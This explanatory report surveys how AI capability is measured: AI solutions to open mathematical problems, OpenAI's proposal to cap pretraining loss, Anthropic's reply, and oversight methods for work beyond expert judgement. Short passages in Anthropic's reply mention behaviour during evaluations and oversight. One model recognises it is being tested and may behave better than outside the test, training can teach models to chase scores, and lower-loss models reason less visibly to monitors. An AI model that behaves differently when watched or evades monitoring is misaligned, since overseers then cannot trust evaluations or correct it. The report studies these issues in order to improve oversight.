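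Comparing how quickly AI systems and mathematicians resolve well-known open problems avoids a weakness of most human baselines, because it uses the record of a whole profession over half a century instead of a few dozen people tested on one afternoon. AI systems are superhuman in the strict sense at resolving such problems in a given number of months. But the comparison measures only speed, and doesn't show that people could never have solved the same problems.

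It also reveals little about how the systems succeed. In Binder's top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what people resolved over the previous decade, although some mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques rather than new theory. That description may undervalue the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's October solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

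### Attempts that nobody reports

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of results on problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried at that price without success. If it tried 500 problems to get these ten results, each solution cost up to $100,000, and the model failed 98% of the time.

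The mathematician Terence Tao raised the same objection in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, and he also objected that costs were undisclosed and the amount of human help was unclear. The October release partly addressed the objection by giving the number of problems attempted, but it included the prompts for only ten of the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* fixes the problems and the budget in advance, and Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution costs about $10,000, including the cost of failed attempts.

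### Problems that work only once

After somebody publishes a solution, later models can look it up or may have learned it in training. An open problem can therefore measure progress only once, whereas an ordinary exam question can stay useful for years if its answer stays secret. One solution can also give away the answers to other problems. The weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard in September, but it follows directly from the full hypothesis, so it was useless as a test after 20 November.

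Removing solved problems makes the remaining set harder. Suppose a model solves the ten easiest problems out of 50, and the organisers retire them. An equally good model released a month later may then solve none and look much worse. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture that was resolved before a model's training data ends, and comparing all models on what is left. This is fair, but if conjectures keep being resolved at the present rate, the set could become very small, and the conjectures left would be the ones no earlier model had solved. UQ has more than 7,000 candidate questions in reserve, though not all would pass human review.

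### Age, fame and difficulty

The time a problem has been open is not a reliable measure of its difficulty, though news reports often mention it. Some problems stay open because nobody works on them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős, has found that many were obscure until the site made them popular, and that AI often solved them with small changes to well-known techniques. Other problems were listed as open when they had already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that somebody had solved some of these years earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems, but the solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

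A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, even when many people have tried to solve it. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures, including one from 1931 that was probably Erdős's oldest open question. It made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, which are probably all newer, and solved none.

A problem's fame is no better at predicting whether it will be solved. Binder found that people resolve famous and obscure problems at about the same rate, and so do AI systems. Famous problems may well be harder, but more people work on them and AI companies probably spend more on them, so the effects could cancel out. Judgements of a problem's importance can also change after it is solved. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI solution, because it had decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right.

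### When checking becomes the slow part

Open problems are useful as tests because checking an answer is easier than finding one, but for long proofs in ordinary prose the difference can be small. In February 2026, OpenAI released its model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a project that uses research questions whose proofs mathematicians have kept unpublished. OpenAI initially thought one attempt was probably correct, but concluded that the attempt was wrong after other mathematicians commented on it.

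In the project's second round, thirty referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reviews. Reviewers may also be unable to follow the manuscripts. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University about a colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

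Lean can check cheaply whether a proof is correct, but the proof must first be written in Lean, which can be expensive. Binder estimates that finding a solution cost about $110 in computing on average, and that writing one in Lean cost about $940. The two figures come from different sets of problems and are very uncertain, and the first leaves out exceptions such as a $2.7 million solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Still, they suggest that writing a proof in a form a computer can check often costs more than finding it.

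A verified proof may not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their summaries of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a future in which AI is reliably superhuman at mathematics and the subject stalls anyway, though he doesn't predict it. He has also written that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A benchmark of open problems leaves that work to the people who choose the problems, and proof checkers don't measure whether a problem was worth posing.

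## Prediction loss as a measure of capability

Open problems are hard to reuse, and a system that solves none of them gets no useful score. Researchers can instead measure how well a language model predicts text, which gives every model a precise score without anyone having to write questions or mark answers. AI companies have long used this measure in their own research but rarely published the results. In November 2026, OpenAI published its figures and proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to AI development.

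### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text, and perplexity is e^loss.

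Suppose a text starts "She poured the tea" and continues "into a chipped cup".

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| into | 50% | 0.69 |
| a | 40% | 0.92 |
| chipped | 1% | 4.61 |
| cup | 80% | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.61 |

The perplexity is e^1.61, or about 5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

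Researchers run the test on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. The text supplies its own answers, as the hidden end of the video does in DiceBench, so the examiner doesn't need to know anything about the subject. People also write new text every day, so the test can't run out of items.

Pachocki (2026) points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction is equivalent to compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so "cup" takes a third of a bit and "chipped" takes 6.6. A model that predicts a text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

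### The lowest possible loss

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a page lists the results of fair coin tosses, the best possible prediction for each is 50%, and the loss can't average less than ln 2, or 0.69. In general,

expected loss = *H* + *D*

where *H* is the unpredictability of the text itself and *D* is the excess caused by errors in the model's probabilities. *D* is zero for a perfect predictor and positive for any other.

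Human skill doesn't appear in this formula, so the scale continues past the human level. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist who has done an experiment can type the result, but the model has to predict it from the description.

However, a perfect predictor of human text would not necessarily write anything superhuman. Text generated from its probabilities would look exactly like text written by people. If the predictor had to continue a page about an unsolved problem, it would seldom write a solution, because people seldom do.

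*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an approach by Barnett and Besiroglu that converts the excess *D* into the length of text over which a model could pass for a person. Suppose an ideal judge knows how probable each text is for people and for the model. Each token of a text that a person wrote gives the judge, on average, *D* units of evidence that the model did not write it. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or about 4.6 units, which takes about 46 tokens if *D* is 0.1 and 460 if *D* is 0.01. Near the floor, a small reduction in loss can therefore greatly increase this length. But researchers can measure only the sum of *H* and *D*, and nobody knows exactly how much of the loss is excess.

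### How people compare at predicting text

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

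Some of the gap came from the unfamiliar way the software splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Measuring people's perplexity was harder, because nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by a small model. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities that ranged from 1% to 99%. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because the estimate covers only 120 places in the text, some participants found the scoring confusing, and overconfident people get a high perplexity even if they understand the text well.

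Participants in the first experiment didn't give probabilities, so overconfidence can't explain its result. GPT-Neo-125M beat the best person tested at guessing the next token, which makes it superhuman at that task by the strict definition. Yet models of that size were much worse than people at writing a coherent page. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate the chances of every possible one, including rare names and odd formatting. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

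Hardly anyone needs to guess the next token of a web page, so beating people at it has little value in itself. Models also beat people at it years before they could beat experts at mathematics or programming. Researchers therefore can't use the human score on this task to determine the loss at which a model will overtake people at work they care about. Instead, they have to compare the losses of different models with what those models can do.

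### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki published such a comparison of 13 OpenAI models on 22 November 2026, using a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own software. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives exact figures of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

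Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, so a low loss can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training, and regardless of how much of the development process AI has taken over. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

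Companies would agree not to train models below a certain prediction loss until people could understand and monitor AI systems well enough. They might, for example, wait for a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They would then set the next limit.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not name a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

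The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score shows where someone stands among other people, but even tiny models beat people at predicting text. Setting a limit "relative to people" would therefore require other evidence about what models can do at each loss.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and their floor is unknown, which makes the size of an improvement hard to judge. The loss fell by 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. That drop removed 18% of the remaining loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but nearly half if it is 0.70.

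### The sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell slowly for three years and then much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take about 17 months to reach 0.70.

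Several people have questioned how much the curve shows. One problem is that the loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models give a document the same probability, for a total loss of 1,200. If one tokenizer splits the document into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80, although the models predict the text equally well.

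OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, which usually means fewer and longer tokens, so an uncorrected curve would probably understate progress between those two models. A missing correction couldn't explain the curve's fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Tokenizer differences affect comparisons between companies more seriously. Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

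Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves most of this problem, if everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily prepare a shared test.

OpenAI also says its held-out sample is small. Every model predicts the same sample, so much of the sampling error cancels when researchers compare models. But a small sample from one company's code may not represent other kinds of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The loss could fall suddenly without a general improvement if, for example, newer models had trained on more code in the style of OpenAI's own. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

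Even if the fall is real, it may not be a lasting trend. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and was now catching up. In March 2026, Greg Brockman described a new model as the combined result of two years of research. On this view, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and computing power, and the decline should slow again once the backlog is used up.

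Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.04 a year. The rate of improvement roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold, so a general speed-up across the industry might account for only part of OpenAI's increase.

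### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The best evidence for using loss as a measure of ability comes from controlled experiments. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But the researchers compared only models with the same source of text, tokenizer and basic design, and they tested them straight after pretraining.

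Commercial models go through further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. This can greatly improve what the model does without changing the loss of the pretrained model underneath. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these figures:

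| Model | Pretraining loss (developer's own scale) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but their index scores rise by more than ten points. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

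GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for a limit based on loss. It predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Smaller reversals occur among recent Anthropic models. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

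The two measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but the index made no comparable jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. If newer models gain less from these tokens, their index scores would rise less than their losses suggest.

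The index may not always be right when it disagrees with loss. Its scores depend on which benchmarks it includes and how testers run the models. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, which may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. But this doesn't easily explain the large differences among each company's own models. Loss is precisely defined, but a difference of 0.01 doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in what a model can do. *General capability* compares loss to reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly but is only loosely related to how well someone reasons.

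### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also considers loss a better guide to ability than the amount of computing used in training, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress. According to Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, the threshold that several US laws use to identify the most advanced models. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the first being that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

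Loss is also easy to manipulate, and a lower limit on it would give companies a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. They could change how training ends, add other training goals, or use test text in a format the model isn't used to. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there.

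A less obvious version of the same trick would still get around a limit. Suppose one token in a thousand is of some rare type, and a developer trains the model to give such tokens a probability of one in ten trillion. Each of these tokens adds about 30 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.03. That is as large as the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model.

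Kaplan argues that a company couldn't lower its capability index so easily, because it would have to make a worse product or lie about the results. This is mostly right, although a company could still manipulate the index somewhat by changing the testing conditions. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the games.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much more intensively, or move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one rewards a model can teach it to chase scores or behave badly in other ways.

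As evidence that better pretraining may be safer, Kaplan cites automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through the later stages of training together. From weakest to strongest, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models are very few. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would have outside the test.

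OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test models before release. This combination would catch a model like o3, which a limit on loss alone would miss, but companies would have to agree on several measurements instead of one.

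How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how fast models can improve without better pretraining. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), using reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. But the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would probably put more effort into other ways of improving models.

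## Work that people cannot mark reliably

A low prediction loss doesn't show whether a model gives good medical or legal advice. People usually have to judge this kind of work themselves. If a system becomes better at the work than its judges, their opinions may no longer be reliable.

Manheim argues that people could fail to notice when AI becomes far better than the best people. Chess engines can play each other and computers can check proofs, but much other work has no contest or objective check, so testers compare the system's answers with those of experts. This stops working once the system overtakes the experts, because it is then marked wrong when it is right and they are mistaken. Grandmasters' grades for chess moves have the same problem. Developers may still be able to improve their systems at that point, but they can't measure by how much.

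Even a good objective measure can miss large differences. Manheim considers self-driving cars already safer than human drivers because they get into fewer accidents. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody finds out which would still be safe at twice the speed. Manheim also doubts that people could distinguish cars that avoid accidents caused by other drivers from cars that don't. This is less convincing, since the better cars would have fewer accidents on record over enough miles.

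### A cancer that no radiologist sees

One of Manheim's examples is a system that detects cancers no human can see on a scan. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. Radiologists can see only 80 of the cancers, so their answer key lists 80 people as ill and 920 as healthy. System A is about as good as the radiologists, while system B also finds most of the cancers they miss.

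| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancers found (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Hidden cancers found (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
| Healthy people flagged (of 900) | 4 | 4 |
| Mistakes according to the key | 8 | 20 |
| Actual mistakes | 28 | 10 |

B makes little more than a third as many mistakes as A. But when both are marked against the key, B appears to make two and a half times as many, because the 15 hidden cancers it finds all count as false alarms.

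For yes-or-no questions, the effect is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of items on which the key is wrong, *a* the system's accuracy on the items where the key is right, and *b* its accuracy on the items where the key is wrong. Then

true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *b*)

Any improvement in *b* raises the true accuracy and lowers the score by the same amount. In the example *e* is 2%, so a perfect system would score 98%, while a system that copied all the radiologists' mistakes would score 100%. The key can still rank weak systems well. If one system gets 60% of the sound items right and another gets 95%, the remaining 2% of items can't change their order. The ranking becomes unreliable only when *a* is close to 100% for all the leading systems.

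Test makers have the same problem with the faulty items in MMLU, but an expert who looked at those items again could find the fault. In the cancer example, the best experts available have already looked. They may still be able to correct the key if the system marks where it detects a tumour, since a faint shadow can be easy to miss but obvious once pointed out. But if the system relies on a pattern too subtle for any human eye, marking the place won't help them.

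### When later outcomes settle the question

Hidden cancers often grow until doctors can see them. System B flagged 19 people whom the key lists as healthy, and 15 of them have cancer. If all the hidden cancers become visible within a year, 15 of those 19 people will get a diagnosis, compared with 5 of the other 901 listed as healthy. Chance couldn't plausibly explain such a difference, and testers could then use the diagnoses to correct the key.

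A hospital can check a new system's warnings by running it on old scans from patients whose later histories are already in its records. It doesn't have to wait a year for the outcomes or decide whether to withhold a warning that may be right. Manheim therefore seems too pessimistic in thinking it unlikely that anyone would bother to check.

Old records also avoid a bias that would affect a study of new patients. Doctors who know that the system has flagged someone will examine that person more closely, so they will find more cancers in the flagged group even if the system picks people at random. Both kinds of study leave some uncertainty, because a cancer that appears after a year may have started after the scan, and one that was present at the scan may grow so slowly that nobody ever finds it.

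Outcomes are much less useful for judging treatment recommendations, because nobody sees what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Suppose a system recommends treatments for 100 patients, and their doctors accept 70 of the recommendations and refuse 30. The 70 patients get the treatment their doctors would have chosen anyway. The system's advice could prove better than the doctors' only in the other 30 cases, where nobody follows it. If the doctors refuse because textbooks warn against the treatment, they will regard the refusals as evidence that the system makes dangerous mistakes.

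A randomised trial could settle the question, but doctors and an ethics committee would first have to agree that the treatment was worth trying. They might accept an unusual dose of a familiar drug and refuse a drug that is normally harmful to such patients. Human judgement would therefore decide which recommendations got a test, and the ones furthest from current medical knowledge would be the least likely to get one. A system might overcome this slowly, if successes with mildly surprising treatments made doctors willing to test stranger ones. Even that isn't possible for a decision people make only once, such as adopting a national constitution on an AI system's advice, because there is no otherwise identical country to compare the result with.

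### Catching a system in a contradiction

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed a way to find errors without knowing the right answers. They ask a system related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong. In their tests, a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

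Contradictions put a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If a system gives incompatible answers to 10% of pairs of questions, at least one answer in twenty is wrong, however expert the system is. The same applies to probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two chances add up to 20 percentage points too much, though nobody can tell yet which figure is further off.

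Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated such checks for forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One of their measures is based on the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecaster. At the prices implied by the 70% and 50% forecasts, a bettor could sell the forecaster a ticket paying $1 on each outcome, collect $1.20 in total and pay out only $1. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast more accurately, as measured by Brier scores once the results were known. Consistency might therefore give an early indication of accuracy on questions that will take years to resolve.

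But a system can be consistent and wrong. If testers rotated each medical scan by two degrees and checked that the diagnosis stayed the same, a program that called every scan healthy would pass. Like UQ's screening of answers to unsolved questions, these checks are better at rejecting answers than at confirming them. They can show that a system isn't perfect, but not that it is better than people. If developers trained a system to avoid contradictions, a good result would also be weaker evidence of accuracy.

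### Specialists who rule answers out

Some questions involve too many fields for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but be quite sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the testers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the testers know the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they know that one answer is wrong, and they check whether the system chose it.

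A system that is right never chooses the rejected answer. A system that is wrong has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and because the testers picked the specialist at random, the chance that it is the rejected one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the system's accuracy, the share *q* of questions on which it avoids the rejected answer is therefore 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Solving for *A* gives the estimate:

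*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected answer 93% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 93% − 200%, or 79%.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise, because the formula multiplies random error in *q* by *K* − 1. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, testers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many rejections. That is 3.5 times as many for a system with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, and 71 times for one with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options.

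On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% against the full answer key. The estimate from 300 rejections was 77.0%, with a standard error of about 8 points, while the estimate from 300 full answers was 78.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Adding a larger number of rejections to the 300 full answers reduced the standard error to 1.8 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick one of 16 industries, the estimate from rejections alone was 11%, with a standard error of 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

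No cardiologists or financial analysts took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from existing answer keys, so the experiments confirm the formula but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. If specialists wrongly rejected correct answers in their own field 4% of the time, a perfect system answering four-option questions would get an estimated accuracy of about 96%. As in the cancer example, if a system recognises a heart disease that cardiologists can't detect, they will reject the right answer and the system will lose marks. The method lets testers combine the knowledge of many specialists, but it can't measure ability beyond that of the specialists in their own fields.

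It also needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could be put in this form. When a large piece of software fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault is in theirs. It is hard to see what the list would be for a business strategy or a philosophical essay.

### Judges who listen to stronger models

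Another approach is to have two strong models explain their disagreement to a weaker judge. In a debate, each model defends a fixed answer and the judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, but a persuasive model may still win with a wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the models change their answers. In each of up to five rounds, the models look for the specific claim their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

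The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives averages over two pairs of strong models, three sets of questions and both judges.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge with separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
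| Judge after a joint discussion | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Since one of the two models was always right, choosing between their answers at random would have given 50% accuracy, and the debates did no better. Joint discussion beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but did slightly worse than always choosing the model that was right more often on those questions, without considering any arguments. A real judge might not know which model that was, though past results on questions with known answers would probably give a good idea. The results also varied a great deal. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, joint discussion gave 56.5% accuracy, below the 59.3% from separate arguments.

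The judge contributed very little after a joint discussion. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the wrong answers therefore arose when the model that had been right switched to the other's wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was little help in detecting these errors, because Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that it averaged roughly 70% whether a model was right or wrong.

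Joint discussion beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges in each set of questions but was about three points worse for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people will be the weak judges when AI becomes superhuman. However, no people acted as judges in the study, and a judge who approves almost every consensus isn't really checking the work. The method also assumes that the models are honest, and the questions leave out cases where both models make the same mistake. If two systems agreed that a scan showed a cancer, a radiologist who couldn't see it would not know whether they were right.

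### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, METR added tasks without an objective check to its measurements of AI ability. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in work that matters for automating AI research, where researchers must choose a promising direction long before they know whether it will succeed. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff rated the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

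People did better than the models on the second task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which is based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The published results for the first task seem to conflict. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both judgments could be right if a test can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use in its own research. Faisal adds that the small number of such tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve, and quotes METR's Matt Putz as calling this kind of work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

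The philosophy task probably uses a dataset called LMCA, which METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that a test can't have an answer key for questions like whether people have free will or which moral theory is correct, because nobody knows the answers. But philosophers who disagree about the conclusion often agree on which arguments are good. The dataset therefore contains short positions, critiques of them, and human ratings of 951 critiques. The ratings cover, among other things, how central the point under attack is, how strong the attack is, and whether the critique's claims are correct.

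One position is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. All three gave full marks for strength to another critique, which is that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

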